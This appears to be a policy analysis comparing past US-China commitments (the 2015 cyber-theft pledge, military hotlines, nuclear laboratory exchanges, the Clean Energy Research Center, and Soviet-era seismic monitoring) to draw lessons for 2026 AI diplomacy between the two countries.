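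By the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, American officials were debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals, according to Fortune (2015), which relayed a Washington Post report. In *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith (2015) criticized officials for airing the threat before deciding whether to carry it out. On 16 September Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. The same day, Hackett (2015), in *Obama administration will hold China sanctions after all*, reported that the sanctions would apparently not come before the visit. Chinese companies therefore still faced possible sanctions when Xi arrived, which gave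 him something to gain from an agreement.

On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property by hacking. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) limits this promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", which excludes ordinary spying. For example, a Chinese military unit that stole the design of an American fighter aircraft could use it to build a better missile, but would have broken the pledge if it passed the design to a state-owned aircraft maker to help it win customers. The American company that lost the files could not tell from its own network records which use was intended. Kimmel calls the agreement "short-lived and unenforceable", and notes that neither government trusts the other to judge intent.

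The presidents' spoken versions also differed. In The White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama limits the promise to theft "for commercial advantage", while Xi, speaking through an interpreter, promises not to engage in online theft of intellectual property and says nothing about its purpose. Taken literally, Xi promised more than the fact sheet required. But both men made the same basic commitment in public, side by side, which Trump and Xi did not do for their 2026 understanding on military AI. According to Associated Press' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015), Obama also asked, with Xi standing next to him, "Are words followed by action?" and again raised the possibility of sanctions.

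The fact sheet gave officials much clearer instructions than the AI texts of September 2026 do. It set up a dialogue led by ministers and named the agencies that would attend, including the FBI and China's Ministry of State Security. Participants would review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases, and a hotline would handle disputes over those requests. The first meeting was due by the end of 2015, with two a year after that, and the dialogue kept roughly to this schedule while Obama was in office. In 2017 the Trump administration and Beijing replaced it with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met that October and is not known to have met again.

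### What happened to the break-ins

The best public measurement comes from FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), published nine months after the pledge. From early 2013 to mid-2016, FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 network compromises, or successful break-ins, of which 182 affected American organisations and 80 affected organisations in 25 other countries. The data came from break-ins that FireEye's staff had investigated and from its monitoring of customers' networks. The company thought this gave a reasonable picture of Chinese activity, but its customers were not a random sample of possible victims.

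The number of intrusions active in a month fell from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to China Watch Canada's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply* (2016), a blog's copy of a newspaper report. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90 per cent decline in two years, and said security executives and government advisers thought Beijing appeared to be keeping its word.

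However, the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the presidents' announcement. If the number of intrusions had fallen by the same percentage each month, for a total of 90 per cent over the 24 months to June 2016, it would already have been about 76 per cent below its starting level by September 2015. The real decline was less regular, but most of it could have happened without any pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggests that someone may have arranged it to avoid embarrassing him. If so, that drop was an effect of preparing for the summit rather than of the pledge made there.

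Break-ins also continued after the pledge. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups entered companies' networks in the United States, Europe and Japan. In the spring of 2016, three groups broke into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals used in them, although FireEye did not see them take any data. Another group collected an American technology company's files about navigation software, probably to copy them. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that FireEye still saw intrusions but no longer "data theft at such a volume as before".

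Her remark matters because the study's measure differed slightly from what the presidents had promised. It counted entries into networks, including some for military espionage, which the pledge allowed. A group that kept entering networks but stopped passing secrets to Chinese companies would have kept the pledge without lowering the count. Navigation software also has both military and commercial uses, so an investigator who found that such files had been stolen could not have told whether the theft broke the pledge.

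### Restraint, concealment or reorganisation

American officials mostly saw the decline as real restraint. They said in late 2015 that the Chinese military had reduced its hacking of American companies after the indictments of 2014, China Watch Canada reports. If there was restraint, it was incomplete and did not last. In March 2018 Trump signed a memorandum stating that China conducts and supports intrusions into American companies' networks (Federal Register, 2018). The trade investigation behind it found that the hacking had continued despite the 2015 agreement, according to Asia Times. In November the US Trade Representative said that the theft had become more frequent and more sophisticated since March, FreightWaves' *USTR* reported. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men, whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, with a long hacking campaign against technology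 companies and firms that manage other companies' computer systems.

The Trade Representative was arguing for tariffs, so his office had a reason to describe the hacking in the strongest terms. FireEye had no such reason in 2016, when its customers and the press were crediting Beijing with good behaviour, and it also found that some of the intrusions had never stopped. The evidence that hacking really increased in 2018 is weaker, because nobody appears to have published a later count of the same 72 groups using the same method.

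The hackers may instead have become harder to detect, as Fortune suggested at the time, but this probably explains only part of the decline. If FireEye had been detecting half of all Chinese intrusions in 2014, better concealment alone could account for a 90 per cent fall only if the company was detecting one in twenty by 2016. Individual groups did change their methods. One replaced many of its tools after a report exposed them in late 2014. Another seems to have stopped attacking American organisations and broke into networks in Taiwan, India and Japan, while still using American servers. But a third used the same tools against chemical companies for two years, and FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change. The 2018 charges do fit one version of this explanation, that commercial hacking moved from the military to a more careful intelligence agency.

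FireEye gave considerable weight to changes inside China. Xi was bringing hacking under central control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use the state's computers for private profit. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central group on internet security. On 31 December 2015 he reorganised the PLA and put its cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force. The reorganisation came too late to have started the decline, which began in mid-2014, but it could have prolonged it. The central group, the anti-corruption campaign and the May 2014 indictments of the five officers all came early enough to have started it, so the dates alone can't show whether American prosecutors or Xi's domestic policies had more effect.

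American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that the change was part of a wider effort by Xi, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016). The most plausible explanation is that the change came mainly from his reforms and American pressure, with the pledge itself playing a small role. The reforms and the pressure could have worked together, since Xi would have given up little by promising Obama to stop officers from hacking for profit if he already wanted to stop them. The pledge also gave the United States a standard that Xi had publicly accepted, and American officials cited it against China in 2018.

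The 2015 case also shows that a leader's words influence some of their intended audience more than others. FireEye doubted that the state directed all 72 groups, because they included contractors, nationalist volunteers and criminals as well as soldiers. It expected the groups closest to the government to respond most to changes in its policy. Xi's promise was a prohibition, and people may respond differently to permission, but a state laboratory is still likely to notice a change in his position sooner than a private company.

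### Hotlines and suspended talks

Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed at a summit in autumn 1997 to set up a direct line between the US and Chinese presidents, and it has been in place since 1998. Its first serious test came in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. Clinton said the bombing was a mistake, but even with the direct line, Jiang did not speak to him by telephone until about a week later.

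The two defence ministries agreed on their own line, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. In 2015, during the same state visit that produced the hacking pledge, the White House announced that the two militaries had completed an annex setting rules for crisis communications. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the link. Kimmel writes that the PLA did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

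That explanation suggests a political decision rather than a technical fault, so more reliable equipment would not have helped. Beijing can easily show anger by refusing a call, even when the line is supposed to prevent a misunderstanding. Kimmel fears that Beijing could leave an AI hotline unused in the same way.

China has also suspended whole dialogues in protest over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Pelosi visited the island, it cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including climate change, illegal drugs and cross-border crime. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, which had begun only the previous November, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing did not say on either occasion that the talks themselves had gone badly.

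Summits helped to reopen some of these channels. Beijing had closed the military talks, and they stayed closed for fifteen months until Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to resume them. Chinese officials could not have reopened the talks without political approval, so this is better evidence that a leader's signal matters than anything in the record of the AI talks. It is weaker evidence that such a signal matters to scholars, who had kept meeting throughout.

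China suspended arms control talks with the United States in 2024, two months after the Geneva talks on AI. Nobody has shown that the suspension caused the AI talks to lapse. Four months after the suspension, Xi joined Biden in the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, so the two presidents evidently did not need the arms control talks to agree on a sentence. But the officials who would normally have turned that sentence into more detailed rules no longer had a regular meeting in which to do so.

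### Why some promises did better than others

Pressure beforehand seems to have mattered most where a government had to give up something useful, as China did with commercial hacking. The science agreement needed no threats because China wanted to modernise, and the Carter administration wanted customers for American technology and a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union. A threat of sanctions restrains a government only while it still hopes to avoid them, and once Washington imposed broad tariffs in 2018, Beijing had less to lose by ignoring its hacking pledge.

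The hacking pledge was also partly verifiable. Victims and security companies could detect break-ins without Beijing's help, so the United States could see whether the number fell. But they could not verify the purpose of a theft, which determined whether it broke the pledge. A promise not to enter certain kinds of network at all would have been easier to check, but it would have restricted American spies too.

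The science agreement and the hacking pledge each had a standing body, but only the science agreement's Joint Commission lasted for decades. The hacking dialogue had scheduled meetings but did not survive a change of president. The difference may be that agencies in both countries had budgets, data and research projects that depended on the science agreement, while the ministers in the hacking dialogue mostly met to hear complaints.

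The science agreement was also the best protected from other disputes. China did not include it among the measures of August 2022, and its many sub-agreements would have made it awkward to cancel in a single announcement. But it lost some of its substance even without a formal suspension. CSIS describes scientific cooperation between the two governments as still "highly constrained", so the agreement has lasted partly because keeping it now requires little of either side.

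These cases are too few and too different to show which feature mattered most, but they suggest that promises of talks and telephone lines are the easiest to withdraw. A government can cancel a meeting or ignore a call at once, with little harm to itself, and be sure that the other side will notice. The AI dialogue and the incident channel are both promises of this kind.

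## Past joint work by laboratories and universities, with and without a summit

American and Chinese scientists have also worked together on technical projects, including a system for guarding nuclear material and software that helps buildings use less energy. These projects are a closer test of whether summits enable unofficial work than a hacking pledge or a hotline, because laboratories, universities and companies did the technical work. Presidents launched a joint centre for clean energy research, and their summits led to a nuclear security training centre in Beijing. But the exchanges between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories grew out of contacts that scientists had made themselves, years before there was an official joint programme. For comparison, an American environmental group reached an agreement with Soviet scientists during the Cold War that the American president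 had not asked for.

### The nuclear weapons laboratories

In 1964 Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, worked in the same research group in Copenhagen as Ray Nix, an American who later joined the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Yang visited Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978, about six months before the two countries established diplomatic relations. Over the next sixteen years he put Los Alamos scientists in touch with China's weapons designers and arranged for Americans to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. This history comes from *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) by Siegfried Hecker, who took part in the exchanges. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and was eager to see China's nuclear sites, mainly because he worried about how well its weapons complex guarded nuclear material.

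In February 1994 Yang brought leaders of the Chinese weapons programme to Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Hecker then proposed a joint programme to the Energy Department, which owns the three laboratories. In July Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, wrote to the department asking it to begin exchanges. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), by Nancy Prindle, who managed Sandia's China projects, starts with Einhorn's letter. Hecker replies that "it wasn't quite that simple", because the scientists had been in contact for more than a decade. In both accounts, a middle-ranking official gave the permission, and no president had to mention the subject in public.

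The Chinese side needed little permission to meet American scientists. Yang told Hecker that he could deal directly with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons, if he came as a scientist, but would have to go through the military commission above it if he came as an official. Hecker found that the academy's director could approve foreign visits himself. In 1994, a Chinese weapons laboratory apparently had more freedom to meet Americans than some private Chinese AI companies have now.

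Washington kept tighter control. Officials from six agencies and White House offices oversaw the programme and limited it to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Hecker had wanted to start with basic science, and complains that his laboratory lost the close ties it had built because of the restrictions. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) includes a chapter by Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist who took part in the programme and defends the controls. American delegations travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and reported to counterintelligence staff when they got home. The two governments never signed an agreement on the programme, and each side paid its own costs. At its peak, the American budget supported about two full-time scientists at each of the three laboratories.

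Their largest project was a working demonstration of how to guard nuclear material, held in 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute outside Beijing. The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, real nuclear material, and instruments that measure such material without altering it. The Americans supplied security sensors, a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms, and software to keep an inventory of the material. Chinese officials and plant managers could then see how the parts worked together. Scientists from both countries also wrote a technical guide in English and Chinese that people who had missed the demonstration could use.

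Hecker remembers the demonstration as being in June, but Di Capua says it opened on 21 July, just after President Clinton's summit in Beijing, and calls it the first major nuclear initiative between the two countries since the summit. The project began before the summit, however. The laboratories had been holding preparatory workshops since 1997, and Prindle's article, which describes the situation in June 1998, already gives July as the date of the demonstration.

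The scientists achieved less on other subjects. In August 1997, eighteen Chinese weapons scientists attended a workshop in Beijing on how American laboratories help their government control nuclear exports. China's cabinet issued new export rules the same week, so the workshop came too late to shape them. But one of the academy's representatives concluded that the academy should advise the government in a similar way, because "the government has to listen to us". The Americans had also proposed a joint study of vibrations from mining, so that monitors would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data would help outsiders calculate the power of past Chinese explosions.

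The programme collapsed within a year of the demonstration. A US House committee led by the Republican Christopher Cox was investigating whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. In October 1998 it also began investigating alleged spying at the weapons laboratories. Chinese institutes began to cancel or postpone joint activities in February 1999, after some of the committee's conclusions became public. Sha Zukang, who ran arms control at the Foreign Ministry, withdrew from a meeting at Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's presence would raise tensions further. In March The New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged further contact.

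The first cancellations came only eight months after Clinton had been in Beijing, and he was still president. According to Hecker, Republicans in Congress wanted to blame Clinton's policy of engagement for the loss of missile technology. A president's approval can therefore attract attacks as well as discourage them.

The critics were right about Chinese espionage. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had used it to obtain classified information about American warheads, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But the panel saw value in the contacts between laboratories, including for safety. Di Capua writes that the exchanges never came close to anything that could help China's weapons programme. He had his own work to defend, but Hecker says nobody has proved the accusations about Los Alamos in the decades since.

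Hecker also gives the critics a better argument, probably unintentionally. He thinks the Chinese visitors mainly wanted to learn how American laboratories organise science, and that the Chinese academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. Much of that knowledge came from published descriptions and scientists who had trained in the United States, not from joint work on guarding material. Still, rules protecting classified information would not have stopped visitors from learning how the laboratories organised their work.

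### Attempts to restart the exchanges

Better relations between the two countries' leaders did not bring the laboratory programme back. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to Beijing about resuming it in late 2003, when George W. Bush received China's premier, Wen Jiabao, at the White House. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". In 2008, Barack Obama supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not provide the statement either.

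Qian had personal reasons to insist. The committee's report had spread in the Chinese media, and many people in China believed that the country's famous weapons scientists had merely copied American designs. A president's friendly remark would not have answered that accusation. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, was still calling for the exchanges to resume, starting with less sensitive subjects (Nextgov, *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions*, 2014).

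Cooperation with civilian institutes recovered sooner. SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Officials Conduct Security Demonstration for Chinese Nuclear Power Industry* (2005) reported that American officials held another demonstration in Beijing in October 2005 of ways to prevent the theft of radioactive material. It took place at the same institute as the 1998 demonstration and cost $6 million, according to TerraDaily's *US Works With China On Nuke Security* (2005). Brooks told reporters that, to the best of his knowledge, it was the first of its kind in China. He may have meant that it was more elaborate, or his agency may have forgotten its own laboratories' 1998 demonstration.

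Chinese weapons scientists kept meeting American professors and members of the National Academies after breaking off contact with the American laboratories. Hecker moved to Stanford University in 2005 and organised workshops with them for most of the next two decades, on subjects such as nuclear terrorism and North Korea's weapons. This supports the view that unofficial talks can survive a political crisis. But after the break China restricted joint work on guarding nuclear material to civilian institutes, and Hecker's colleagues could no longer see directly how its weapons complex guarded its own material.

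### The Clean Energy Research Center

Presidents had a much larger part in the clean energy project. In November 2009 Obama and Hu Jintao announced the $150 million U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC), and ministers signed its founding protocol in Beijing, according to CERC's website. The two presidents had told named ministries to explore a new model for joint research, according to CERC's first annual report (2011). Officials therefore had a subject, a budget and an instruction to act. The two countries' presidents gave nobody outside government any of these in their AI statements of 2026.

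The centre was a network of consortia in which universities, government laboratories and companies worked on cleaner coal, cleaner vehicles and energy-efficient buildings. In *Hearing on U.S.-China Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014), Joanna Lewis, a professor at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that the centre had 88 projects and supported about 1,100 researchers. She found that nearly all the projects included both Americans and Chinese.

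The American government probably paid for less than half of the $150 million. US agencies committed about $97 million to all clean energy work with China between the 2008 and 2015 financial years, according to GAO's *U.S.-China Cooperation* (2016), a review by Congress's auditors. Two-thirds of that, about $65 million, went to three programmes, including CERC. Lewis says many companies invested far more of their own money than they received in government support, partly because official involvement helped them get projects approved. Nearly all the American companies said leverage for demonstration projects was one of the main advantages of taking part. Their testimony is good evidence that official backing makes outside work easier, although the backing in this case included a funded programme as well as the presidents' statements.

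The governments took almost two years to settle who would own the results. Officials signed the rules in September 2011, according to the U.S.-China Clean Energy Research Center's *Intellectual Property* page. If an American university and a Chinese carmaker invented a battery part together, for example, they would both own it. If the university invented the part alone, it would have to negotiate in good faith over a licence for the Chinese participants. Each side would keep the technology it had brought to the project. Partners who could not settle a dispute would go to arbitration under United Nations rules, which Lewis calls rare in joint research.

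The centre had launched 15 products by the end of 2015, including software to make buildings more efficient. GAO's auditors could not tell whether this was a good result, because the Energy Department had set no targets. Lewis (2014), in *Managing intellectual property rights in cross-border clean energy collaboration*, found that very few of the centre's inventions came from Americans and Chinese working together. Many participants said the rules had eased their worries, but few had tested those rules. The participants the auditors interviewed had no serious complaint about how the department managed the risks, but were still reluctant to share their technology. So the presidents' backing and a detailed contract brought researchers into the same programme but did not get them to share much of what they knew.

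According to *China-US Clean Energy Research Center (CERC)*, a page from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Obama and Xi extended the centre's mandate in November 2014 to cover 2016 to 2020 and added research on the links between energy and water. The two governments are not known to have extended the mandate again.

### The nuclear security training centre

Obama also held a series of Nuclear Security Summits on keeping nuclear material away from terrorists. As part of that effort, the United States and China agreed in January 2011 to set up a training centre in Beijing. In 2014 Nextgov reported that the two governments were paying for it jointly. Builders finished the centre in December 2015, and it opened on 18 March 2016, two weeks before the last summit. The summit may have given both governments a deadline.

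A summit could pay for the centre's building, but the centre also needed people who knew the subject. Its main technical partner was the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which had hosted the demonstrations of 1998 and 2005. American laboratories had been training Chinese specialists since 1984, and by 1994 five specialists had completed long visits to the United States. The leaders' agreement therefore built on more than 25 years of joint work by Chinese and American scientists.

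Hecker thinks this long collaboration greatly improved security at all of China's nuclear sites. His claim is better supported for the civilian sites, because he admits elsewhere in the article that he doesn't know how much the weapons complex adopted. He describes the centre as one of the most modern of its kind and says it trains people from across the region. But he calls military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent" today.

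### Seismic monitors near a Soviet test site

In 1986 American scientists worked with the Soviet Union without their president's encouragement. Mikhail Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that it could not reliably detect cheating. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic monitors near the main test sites of both countries. American university scientists had instruments running near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan by July. Private donors paid for the American share.

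Gorbachev's halt to testing was a credible signal because his military gave up tests while the Americans continued theirs. Letting foreigners monitor the site also helped him by suggesting he had nothing to hide. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during its tests. The scientists had still collected data on how vibrations travel through the rock in that region, which a government would need to detect small explosions there.

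In 1988 the American and Soviet governments each measured one of the other's nuclear tests at the test site. Seismologists from the two countries had already shown that such access was possible, although the governments also had their own reasons to improve verification. The case suggests that one leader's signal can be enough if the other country's citizens are free to respond. The American seismologists did not need Reagan's support to accept an invitation that their Soviet colleagues could hardly have issued without Gorbachev's.

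### The cases compared

| Case | Leader's signal before the work | Money | Legal terms | Duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear laboratory exchanges | None on this subject. A State Department official approved them | Each side paid its own costs, on a small budget | No agreement between the governments | 1995 to early 1999 | Accusations of spying in Congress, then Chinese cancellations |
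| Clean Energy Research Center | Obama and Hu announced it | $150 million announced, from governments and partners | Protocol between ministries, with rules on ownership and arbitration | 2009 to 2020, as planned | No known extension after 2020 |
| Nuclear security training centre | Obama's Nuclear Security Summits | Both governments | Agreement between the governments | Five years to build, open since 2016 | Still open in 2026, by Hecker's account |
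| Seismic monitors | Gorbachev halted Soviet tests. Reagan did not | Private donors on the American side | Agreement between NRDC and the Soviet Academy | From 1986 | Soviet limits after tests resumed in 1987. Official measurements followed in 1988 |

Leaders mattered most when the work needed a large budget, a new building or several ministries. The nuclear laboratories needed only a few salaries and an official willing to sign a letter. Researchers who want to compare published AI tests have needs closer to those of the laboratories, so a summit may help them less than it helped the US-China Clean Energy Research Center (CERC).

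The table offers little evidence that a summit protects joint work afterwards. The laboratory exchanges collapsed soon after a friendly summit, while the clean energy centre (CERC) survived a change of leader in China and was renewed for a second term. CERC had presidential backing, a formal agreement and a less sensitive subject, and these cases don't show which of the three explains its survival.

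The cases are also well known because the projects went ahead. Suppose that 18 joint projects started, 12 with a leader's endorsement and 6 without. If they came from 40 endorsed proposals and 60 unendorsed ones, endorsement tripled the success rate, from 10 to 30 per cent. But if there were 120 endorsed proposals instead of 40, the rate was 10 per cent in both groups and endorsement made no difference. A history of the 18 successes would look the same either way. The abandoned study of mining vibrations is one of the few recorded examples of a project that never started. Participants in the laboratory exchanges also wrote most of what is known about them, and they had reasons to think their work worthwhile.

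### How AI differs

The American nuclear laboratories belonged to the government, which could decide what their scientists would discuss and pay for the trip. Private companies own most frontier models, so an official could not send their engineers to Beijing with a letter like Einhorn's. CERC is a closer comparison because companies took part, but many of them expected to win business in China. An American AI company that doesn't expect to sell its models there has less reason to risk its secrets.

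AI also changes much faster than the subjects of these earlier projects. The laboratories took four years to get from Einhorn's letter to the demonstration, which is longer than the time between ChatGPT's release and the September 2026 summit. A guide to guarding nuclear material can stay useful for a decade because the material and the ways of stealing it change slowly, but a test for dangerous behaviour in an AI model may be out of date before two governments agree on who owns it. Researchers who already know each other could revise such a test together, so regular contact may be worth more in AI than any single joint product.

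The nuclear scientists could also separate safety from capability more easily than AI researchers can. An alarm on a vault door reveals almost nothing about how to design a warhead, and the laboratories did their secret work in fenced areas closed to visitors. Work on secure test environments for AI allows a similar separation, but tests of hacking ability often don't, because the methods that draw out a model's best performance can also make it a better attacker. Theft of an AI model is also harder to notice, because a thief who copies it leaves the original in place, whereas guards who count the containers in a vault will eventually find that one is missing.
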